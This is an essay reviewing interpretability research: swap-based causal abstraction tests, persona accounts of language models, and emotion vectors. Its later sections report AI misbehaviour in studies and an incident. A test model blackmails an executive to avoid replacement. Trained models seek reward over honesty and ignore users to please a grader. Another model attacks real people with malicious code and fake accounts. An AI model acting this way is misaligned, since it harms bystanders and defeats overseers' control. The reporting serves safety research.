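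Methods that only observed the chip did no better. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them directly helped set it. When they compressed the activity of the whole chip into six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these matches revealed little about how the chip processes information.

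Jonas and Kording thought the experiments would have worked better if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A better theory would also have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. This supports starting with a template, as top-down researchers do. But the template is useful only if the search can fail, so the researcher needs a test that only an adder would pass.

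### Swapping values between two runs

Breaking a part can show that a system needs it, but not what information it carries. To find that out, researchers can replace the part's activations with those from another run and see whether the output changes as expected. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general test. A researcher proposes a procedure, matches each of its intermediate values to a part of the network, and swaps the activations of those parts between runs. If the network's output always changes as the procedure predicts, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it omits most of the detail but gets the causes and effects right.

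Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, adding the first two numbers and storing the result somewhere before it adds the last. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activations at the place where the partial sum should be. Then the researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and pastes in the recorded activations. If the hypothesis is right, the network now has 9 in place of 3 as its partial sum, and it should output 9 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses predict other outputs:

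| What the pasted activations carry | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

One swap is not enough, because activations that carried only b would also give 9 (1 + 5 + 3). Researchers therefore run thousands of swaps and report how often the network gives the predicted output.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this test in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They used GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model starts by adding the first two numbers did better than the hypotheses that it starts with either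 of the other pairs, but it was right for only some of the swaps. The model appeared to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

A much less interesting hypothesis, that the activations carry the total of all three numbers, got a perfect score at every layer. Even in the early layers, where the model had apparently not added anything yet, swapping enough of the activations brought across all three numbers from the other run. The later layers then added them up, so the output was the other run's total, as predicted. A hypothesis can therefore get a perfect score because it specifies too little to fail. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a hypothesis explains and how accurately it fits.

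### When the mapping does the work

The example of (a + b) + c assumes that the partial sum has a location of its own, but networks tend to spread a value over many neurons that also carry other values. Researchers therefore train a mapping that translates the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and translate the result back into activations. Training adjusts the mapping so that as many swaps as possible give the output that the hypothesis predicts.

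The training thus fits the mapping to the hypothesis under test. Researchers usually limit the risk by allowing only linear mappings, which in this case do little more than rotate the coordinates. However, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen without it, and proved that any procedure that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given some fairly mild conditions:

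- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the steps of the procedure in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

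The proof relies on the fact that such a network's activations identify its input. Suppose the network from the earlier example actually adds b and c first. An unrestricted mapping can still recover the input 1, 2 and 3 from the activations, compute 1 + 2, and label the result as the network's partial sum. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that make the remaining layers output 12. The mapping has then carried out the proposed procedure, while the network has only held the input and passed on the answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

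Their experiments used flexible mappings that can be trained in practice, built from small reversible neural networks. In one task, a network received four objects, each a list of four numbers. It had to output "true" if both the first pair and the last pair contained equal objects, or if neither did, and "false" otherwise. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time.

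The most natural procedure is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. With linear mappings, this procedure fitted the first layers well and the last layer much worse, which would have suggested where in the network the comparisons take place. With flexible mappings, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer suggested a location. The procedure even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would score 50%.

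The other task used Pythia, a family of small language models. Given a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the models had to continue with "Juana". The proposed procedure checks the order of the names and picks the first or the second accordingly. The two smallest models never learned the task, and versions with random weights had learned nothing about names or giving. With a flexible mapping, the procedure still scored 100% on the untrained versions of all four sizes.

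The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these untrained networks, and the evidence about them is only experimental. The trainable mappings were also weaker than those in the proof. In the matching task, a procedure that copied the first object and did the rest in one step stayed near 50% whatever mapping the researchers tried. A mapping trained on 1,000 examples could fit almost all of them, but one trained on 1.28 million could not get above 55% even on its own training examples. In practice, a flexible mapping can make many wrong hypotheses pass, but not all of them.

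### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Sutter and colleagues loosened the test, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several explanations can also pass a strict one. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logical steps can produce this result in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check whether the first is true without the second, check whether the second is true without the first, and accept either case.

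The team began with the bottom-up approach. They listed every possible circuit in the network and tested whether each one could still compute the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 got every answer right. For each of the 85, the team went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logical operation consistent with each neuron's activations. This produced 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

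They then worked top-down, starting with just two procedures for "exclusive or" and searching the network for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score on the swap test, including some for each procedure.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one reading, and fewer than 2% had only one mapping. The team could not list every circuit in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

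These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same procedure in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations, but a network with more neurons than it needs might contain two copies. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so many different operations will agree on all of them by accident. Harder tasks make such accidental agreement less likely. When the team trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop after four functions. The dispute over how small networks do modular addition suggests that harder tasks do not remove the problem entirely.

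Méloux and colleagues also ask whether it matters that rival explanations can fit the same network. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could treat rival explanations the same way, as long as they agree on the cases the engineer cares about. But two procedures that agree on every input so far could give different outputs on a new kind of input or after further training, so a safety researcher would want to know which one the network uses. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle this, because several may be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

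### Making the test harder to pass

The obvious remedy is to return to simple mappings such as rotations. A rotation can't compute much, so a high score is more likely to reflect what the network does. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score with a linear mapping rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, whereas the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. A rotation could still capture the circles that language models use to represent numbers, because each circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate.

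A linear test can miss values that a network stores in a form no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store values this way. In one of their own tasks, the linear score for a procedure rose early in training and later fell, while the flexible score stayed high. The network may have stopped using the procedure, or kept it and started to store the values in a more complicated way. The linear score would fall in either case. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings for the language models but admit that they cannot give a formal reason. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model it was supposed to describe.

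Another remedy is to require correct predictions for new inputs. The scores on the Pythia models already came from sentences that the mapping had not seen in training, but the names in them were familiar. When the team used entirely different names for the final test, the flexible mapping failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear mapping did reasonably well. Testing with new names exposed a false finding that testing with new sentences had not revealed. To choose a good test of this kind, a researcher has to guess what the mapping might have memorised.

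Researchers can also run the whole analysis on a network with random weights and use the score as a baseline. A score of 95% on a trained network looks much less impressive if the same procedure scores 80% on an untrained one. This comparison takes little effort and would have immediately revealed the perfect scores on untrained language models.

Both checks help show whether training has put something relevant into the network, but they are less useful for showing which of two sensible procedures it has learned. For that, researchers need a network whose procedure they already know.

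### Networks built around a known procedure

Researchers can train a network to use a particular procedure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by turning the swap test into a training goal. The researcher decides in advance which neurons should carry each intermediate value, swaps those neurons' activations between runs during training, and adjusts the weights until the output changes as the procedure requires.

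Sutter and colleagues used this method to compare two procedures. The input was three pairs of objects. Let L, M and R stand for whether the left, middle and right pairs match. One procedure works out "L and M" and "M and R", and answers yes if either is true. The other works out "L or R", and answers yes if that and M are both true. The two always give the same answer, so nobody could distinguish them by looking at the network's normal behaviour.

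A swap can separate them. Suppose that no pair matches in one run, while the left and middle pairs match in another. Moving the value of "L and M" from the second run into the first should change the answer to yes. Moving the value of "L or R" should leave it at no, because M is still false. The team trained some networks to use one procedure and some to use the other, then tested both procedures on each. From the second layer onward, where the training had placed the intermediate values, the approximate scores were:

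| Procedure built into the network | Procedure tested | Linear mapping | Flexible mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L and M) or (M and R) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| (L and M) or (M and R) | M and (L or R) | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| M and (L or R) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| M and (L or R) | (L and M) or (M and R) | 65% | 100% |

This is the clearest evidence that a wrong mechanism can pass. The trained networks solved the task, and the team scored the mappings on fresh examples, yet the flexible mapping gave the wrong procedure almost the same score as the right one. Comparing against untrained networks would not have helped much. They often scored above 80% on this task, so both procedures would have seemed to gain support from training.

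The linear mapping told the procedures apart, but training had put each value in its own set of neurons, which is the easiest arrangement for a linear mapping to find. Networks that train freely may not separate values so neatly. Even with this arrangement, a wrong procedure scored 75%. A researcher who had thought of only that procedure might have reported it as a partial success, much as "add the first two numbers first" partly fitted GPT-2 small. Testing the rival procedure showed that a much better explanation was available.

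In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) wrote a known procedure into a network's starting weights instead of training it in. The network classifies images of textures and begins as an exact copy of the scattering transform, a standard method from signal processing. The method compares each part of an image with wavelets, small patches of ripples at various sizes and angles, and records how strongly they match. It then repeats the comparison on the results and averages over the image. Two photographs of gravel have different stones in different places, but their averages should be similar.

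The team then trained the network on labelled images, sometimes with a penalty for moving the weights from their starting values. On everyday textures, the original procedure classified 35% of the test images correctly. Training raised this to 43% without the penalty and 41% with the strongest penalty. To check whether training had preserved the procedure, Zhang and colleagues compared each trained filter with the closest wavelet of the original type. The filters stayed much closer to wavelets than did filters that had started from random values and moved the same distance. With the strongest penalty, the trained filters' angles and sizes hardly changed.

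The known answer is only approximate after training, because the network also learns to combine information in ways that the original procedure does not. It is least reliable on data that the procedure suits least. Keeping the network interpretable made it considerably less accurate on photographs of materials, which look less like pure textures. The original procedure scored 41% on these, the strongly penalised network 50%, the unpenalised one 57% and a rival design 70%.

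Zhang and colleagues wanted networks that learn from few examples and whose weights keep a meaning, but their network would also make a good blind test. One group could give it to another without saying how it began, and see whether the second group's tools recover the wavelets. Unlike a network trained to pass the swap test, it doesn't inherently favor one interpretability method. It also works on real photographs, so it is a more realistic test than logical puzzles with a handful of inputs. Success would still not guarantee that the same tools work on a language model, whose procedures may be unlike any known signal-processing method.

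### Human templates and elegant principles

A person might use the procedures that scored so well on untrained networks. People compare the objects in each pair, and they can keep track of who gave the mango to whom. A researcher who expected a language model to work like a person could have "found" the human procedure in an untrained model. Experiments that search for emotions in a model and then use them to steer it carry a similar risk if the researcher tries only the human explanation.

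The theorem also applies to procedures that no person would use, so preferring elegant mathematics to psychology does not avoid the problem. An unrestricted mapping could match a network to a procedure based on circles and waves as easily as to one based on carrying digits, so a perfect score would give no reason to prefer either procedure.

General principles have an advantage over a mapping fitted to one network because they can make predictions about networks nobody has examined yet, and those predictions can fail. For example, one account of modular addition predicted how the number of frequencies would grow with the modulus, and the next network could have contradicted it. But a principle has this advantage only if it is precise. The claim that a layer "carries the information needed for the answer" would pass at every layer of GPT-2 small, for the same reason that the hypothesis about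 the total did.

A principle can also be safer because it claims less. The networks with three pairs of objects answer yes when the middle pair and at least one other pair match. This describes what both kinds of network compute, and no swap test could refute it. But predicting what happens when part of a network changes requires saying which intermediate values the network uses. The most useful precaution then is to work out a serious rival procedure and test it just as hard, with the same kind of mapping and on the same inputs.

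## Experiments that look for human psychology inside language models

Anyone who searches a language model for fear, ambition or dishonesty needs a reason to expect them there, because a flexible enough search will find almost anything. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer the best reason so far in *The Persona Selection Model*, building on the point that a network predicts human writing better if it keeps track of what people believe and want. In one of their examples, David's former colleague asks him for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and a model that has only been pre-trained continues the story by having David give her a lukewarm one.

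After pre-training, the network can therefore simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. On this account, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. People who use an AI assistant mostly interact with that character.

Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant character, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network. Similarly, a novelist can write a jealous husband without being jealous, and a reader who understands jealousy can often predict what the husband will do. On this view, the human template only has to describe the character. In Marr's terms, it describes what the network computes, which is roughly what this character would say next, but not the algorithm the network uses.

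### Narrow training that spreads

The persona selection model predicts that training the Assistant to give a particular answer to a request will make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer, which affects how it behaves on other tasks. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. People who slip security holes into a stranger's program are more likely than most to be malicious, and the model went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. In a related case, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds, which suggest a nineteenth-century speaker, stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did from 1876 to 1889.

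Bayes' rule gives one way to picture this, with each training example as evidence about who is speaking:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character).

Suppose the network starts with a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious assistant would write insecure code half the time and an honest one 2% of the time. One example of insecure code raises the chance of malice to 20%, and a second raises it to 86%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would probably have written it, so the examples would hardly change the odds. The numbers are invented, but researchers have seen this effect. When they reworded the requests to ask for the same insecure code, training on it did not make the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support the strictest version of this picture, in which training only revises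 such probabilities.

The persona account explains these results well, but an account without personas might explain them too. A network could have a single internal pattern for all kinds of bad conduct. Training on insecure code might strengthen that pattern, and the model would then produce threats without representing a character who holds a view about humanity. A pattern for nineteenth-century prose could explain the bird results in the same way. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by behaviour alone, so they have also looked at the activations.

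### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made broadly malicious. They split the models' activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and found several that had become more active after the training. Marks and colleagues report that one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. Steering with it could increase or suppress the behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text, so the narrow training had apparently strengthened something already in the model.

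Chen and colleagues worked top-down from chosen traits, such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait they found a direction in the activations, which they called a persona vector, and adding the vector produced the trait. Training data, instructions and examples in the prompt could move a model along the same directions. The "evil" vector broke down into finer features, such as ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which respond to ordinary text about those things.

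The Assistant seems to belong among these characters. Lu and colleagues found a direction, the Assistant axis, with the Assistant at one extreme and helpful, professional human types nearby. Steering models away from the Assistant seemed to make them stop identifying as AI assistants, and emotional conversations could also shift them somewhat in that direction. The axis exists before post-training, when it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

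The experiments are better evidence than the behaviour alone because they include interventions and show that the network uses some of the same representations for the Assistant as for characters in its training text. But they don't show a whole character, which would have beliefs and aims that fit together. "Evil" is one trait, and a model that turns nasty when researchers add a nastiness vector could be using the more mundane mechanism.

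Marks and colleagues also warn about a streetlight effect. Features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates from scratch. If so, researchers will mostly find familiar features because they can read those more easily. In a study by Minder and colleagues, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. This may mean that post-training adds little, or that the method misses much of what post-training adds.

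### Mistakes that no character would make

Some language model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. Models capable of advanced mathematics have given 9.11 as larger than 9.9 and miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and changed its answer. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to imagine a character whom such a string would persuade.

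To explain these cases, Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right figure, or may have used the number for another purpose, such as a coded message to the reader. Only this last case would count against the persona account, because the author would no longer be trying to write what the character would say. They think the odd mistakes occur mostly because the network is portraying the Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. They suggest that the gibberish strings exploit a fault in the network, much as intoxicating the author could change how a character behaves.

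The explanation is reasonable for counting letters, since a writer who can't count them can't write a character who does. But if we used it freely, it would protect the persona account from almost any evidence, because we could count human-like behaviour as support and attribute strange behaviour to a lack of skill. A fair test needs a case where the network clearly has the ability but the model doesn't do what the Assistant's known character predicts.

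### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They are most concerned with agency, which roughly means preferring some future states and acting to bring them about. At one extreme is the popular picture of the network as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals. At the other extreme, the network runs the character but has no goals of its own, like an operating system or a set of physical laws.

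An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that chooses which character to use. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies, or it might play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so the system deceives its users without simulating a liar. A researcher who looked for the pattern that accompanies lying in human characters might not find it.

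Post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines, as an experiment by Marks and colleagues shows. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the network before post-training usually gave each outcome about 50%. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into text written as someone else. The network may also have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The result rules out the view that post-training leaves a pure predictor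 of text, but it rules out little else.

Networks can become goal-directed without imitating anyone, since some have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without studying human games. Marks and colleagues still think personas probably account for most of the behavior of today's assistants, because reusing them is an easy way for a network to satisfy the post-training objective, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different vertebrates. Their second reason is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities a network already has, though they think this reason may weaken as developers do far more post-training. They are less sure how that increase will affect the argument from reuse, and they had not noticed the persona account predicting less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

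### How to compute an emotion vector

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the same company's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the most detailed search for a human state inside a model. Lindsey and Olah co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on the persona selection model.

The team listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. This comes to about 205,000 stories. They recorded the activations for each story from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and averaged them. The vector for an emotion e is

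v(e) = m(e) − m,

where m(e) is the average over the stories about e and m is the average across all the emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short stories. To remove other influences, the team took some emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in their activations, and deleted those directions from every vector.

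A vector built this way might respond only to emotional words. To check, the team gave the model messages in which a user had taken Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and changed only the dose. In one message, the user is free of pain, feels great and wants help getting more Tylenol. When the dose was changed from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. Both versions used nearly the same cheerful words, so the vector seems to respond to what the situation means.

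The arrangement of the vectors also looks human. Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. The two main directions along which the vectors differ correlate with people's ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81) and intensity (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, and they suspect that a simple program that turns words into lists of numbers would show much the same pattern. The pattern confirms that the vectors have sensible meanings, but it is little evidence of whether the model uses them as people use emotions.

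### From feelings to preferences

If the model uses the vectors, they should affect its choices. The team wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly, and asked the model which it would prefer, two at a time. They used its answers to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and the fraud 583.

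They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the vectors were on the words describing it. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (r = 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (r = −0.74). Each vector alone accounts for roughly half of the variation in the ratings.

They then steered the model on the words for only half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another would win about 77% of their comparisons after gaining 212 points, and about 15% after losing 303. They repeated this with 35 vectors, and those that had correlated more strongly with preference also tended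 to change it more (r = 0.85).

The agreement across 35 vectors is more convincing than two striking examples, but it doesn't amount to 35 separate confirmations, because many of the vectors point in similar directions and they differ mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant they are. A single scale from good to bad might therefore produce much of the pattern, with nothing specific to bliss or hostility. Steering on the description of an activity could also change how the model represents the activity rather than how the Assistant feels, just as someone might turn down a job because the advertisement sounds hostile, without becoming hostile themselves.

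### A feeling without a lasting mood

A person who is upset usually stays upset for a while, even when talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting emotional state in a language model and didn't find one. Their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. In a conversation between an excited user and a composed Assistant, the "calm" vector is barely active on the user's message but active on the reply. The vectors' activity just before the reply begins predicts the reply's emotional tone better (r = 0.87) than their activity at the end of the user's message does (r = 0.59).

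Sofroniew and colleagues then tried to train a probe for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a character feels one of 15 emotions but may hide it, discuss a neutral topic, write a story or talk about other people. On dialogues held out from training, the probe's accuracy was 39% for neutral topics and between 71% and 83% in the other conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the passages that produced the strongest responses had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

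The model may still keep track of the Assistant's emotions. A transformer's attention layers can draw on any earlier part of the conversation, so the model could retrieve the relevant emotion when needed. It might also store the emotion in a form that a simple probe can't read. Either way, a mechanism quite different from a persistent state in a brain would produce the same outward consistency. Someone who expected a human mechanism would look for a pattern that stays active, fail to find it, and perhaps wrongly conclude that emotion plays no part in the model's behaviour.

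The vectors aren't specific to the Assistant, either. The model uses one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other party. Both sets stay much the same when the human and the Assistant swap places, or when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replace them. The persona selection model would predict this, since the network should use the same tools to represent the Assistant as anyone else. It also means that activity in the "afraid" vector needs careful interpretation, because it can reflect a frightened user, a frightened character or a reply about fear.

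Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model's representations of emotion concepts help to produce behaviour modelled on that of people influenced by an emotion. They call this "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything.

### Desperation and blackmail

Human concepts would be most useful to safety researchers if they helped predict harmful behaviour. In one standard test, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, a senior executive, is about to restrict it and is having an affair. In the example Sofroniew and colleagues analyse, the "desperate" vector rises sharply when Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair private. It is high again when Alex notes that seven minutes remain, and when Alex decides to let Kyle know what it has read.

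The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone, so the team used an earlier snapshot. In a version of the story where a new AI system will replace Alex, that snapshot blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs without steering. Across the steering experiments, adding the "desperate" vector substantially raised the rate of blackmail and subtracting it lowered the rate. The "calm" vector had the opposite effects. The paper reports that emotion vectors also influence sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to pass the check on its work without doing the task properly.

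Subtracting the "desperate" vector is more informative than adding it. Adding a large amount shows what the vector can do, but the model might normally blackmail for some other reason. A lower blackmail rate after subtraction suggests that the vector's ordinary level contributes. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations must be involved, some unlike anything human.

The blackmail score could mislead. When the team subtracted a large amount of "calm", the model often told the whole company about the affair instead of using it for blackmail. These cases did not count towards the score, although they were hardly an improvement. Someone thinking in terms of human psychology would probably have expected something like this, since a person who has lost all composure may not stop to bargain.

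### Beliefs, desires and who has them

In the blackmail story, the first sharp rise in "desperate" comes from Kyle's plea, but even a perfect reading of that vector wouldn't show who is desperate or about what. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that researchers need to find both concepts and attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the bridge is closed". A driver can believe it, a protester can desire it, and a planner can suppose it for the sake of argument. All three use the same concepts, so a tool that detects only concepts can't distinguish their attitudes.

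Chalmers treats belief and desire as the standard examples, along with intention and supposition. People constantly explain one another's actions this way, as in "she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry." An AI system's model of the world corresponds to belief and its goals correspond to desire, so the system is hard to understand without them. He also allows for a more scientific version with degrees of confidence and utilities, which measure how much an outcome is worth to the agent. He separates occurrent attitudes, which are active now, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France.

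The proposal sets the right standard for an explanation but faces several objections. One is that different pairs of belief and desire can lead to the same act. A model might attack a computer because it has no wish to harm anyone and believes the computer is a dummy, or because it knows the owner is real and cares more about finishing its task than about the harm. This is the problem of identifiability again, and it matters more here because the two explanations call for different remedies.

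If Marks and colleagues are right, the network represents the beliefs of many characters, including the Assistant's. If a tool finds a representation of "the owner is not real", researchers would still have to show which character believes it and whether it guides the model's actions. Beliefs and desires may also be the wrong things to look for. Some philosophers, most famously Paul Churchland, have argued that explaining behavior by beliefs and desires is a poor theory even of people, and a network may rely on concepts that people have no words for. Chalmers could reply that such explanations work well for people, whatever their faults as a theory. Experiments can test whether they also work for models by changing what a model believes and observing what it does.

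### Changing a belief to reveal a goal

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this to identify a model's goal. During reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards some outputs over others, an automatic grader usually scores the model's work. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second kind of model a reward-seeker.

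To separate them, they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. Stating the beliefs in the prompt might have looked like a test, so they trained each copy on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f),

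where R is how often the model's code has the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To test the method on cases with known answers, the team first trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. An early form of the experiment described only one authority's preferences and failed to tell these versions apart. For example, a model trained to please the leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. Describing two authorities with conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity, and the method then identified the right authority for every version on short programming tasks.

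Højmark and colleagues applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job:

| Snapshot | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
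| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early snapshot and by nearly 70 in the late one. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences among the other authorities changed little. The size of the effect varied between tests, and the team limits its claims to coding.

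Either side could claim the result of this experiment, which was not designed to test the persona selection model. Perhaps training had turned the Assistant into a familiar kind of character, the student who cares more about the examiner than the subject. But Marks and colleagues had also said that much heavier post-training would give networks opportunities to develop goals from outside any persona. If that happened, one would expect a habit that grows with reinforcement learning. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but the model notices data showing that a grader rewards even ones and deliberately ignores the user. A cynical student might do the same, and so might a system that has only learned to look for the scoring rule.

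Evidence from the model's activations could help decide whether the student is a good template. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently according to how easy they are to cheat, and that steering against its representation of the grader changes its behaviour and lowers its training reward. If that representation also responds to anxious exam candidates in ordinary text, and did so before post-training, the student would be a good template. If it first appears during reinforcement learning and doesn't respond to anything human, the student would be a much less useful template.

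### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

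Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. This suggests the kind of explanation Chalmers has in mind, in which the model did not want to hurt anyone but falsely believed that its targets weren't real. If so, correcting the belief should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulator that had no internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The team took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added up to sixteen clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the rules.

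After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but its behavior did not change. Even with all sixteen clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs out of 25. The instruction mostly stopped the model, even though the clarifications already gave facts that would have given a decent person the same reason to stop.

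Of the seven models the team compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. "Attack" here includes steps to prepare for one. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

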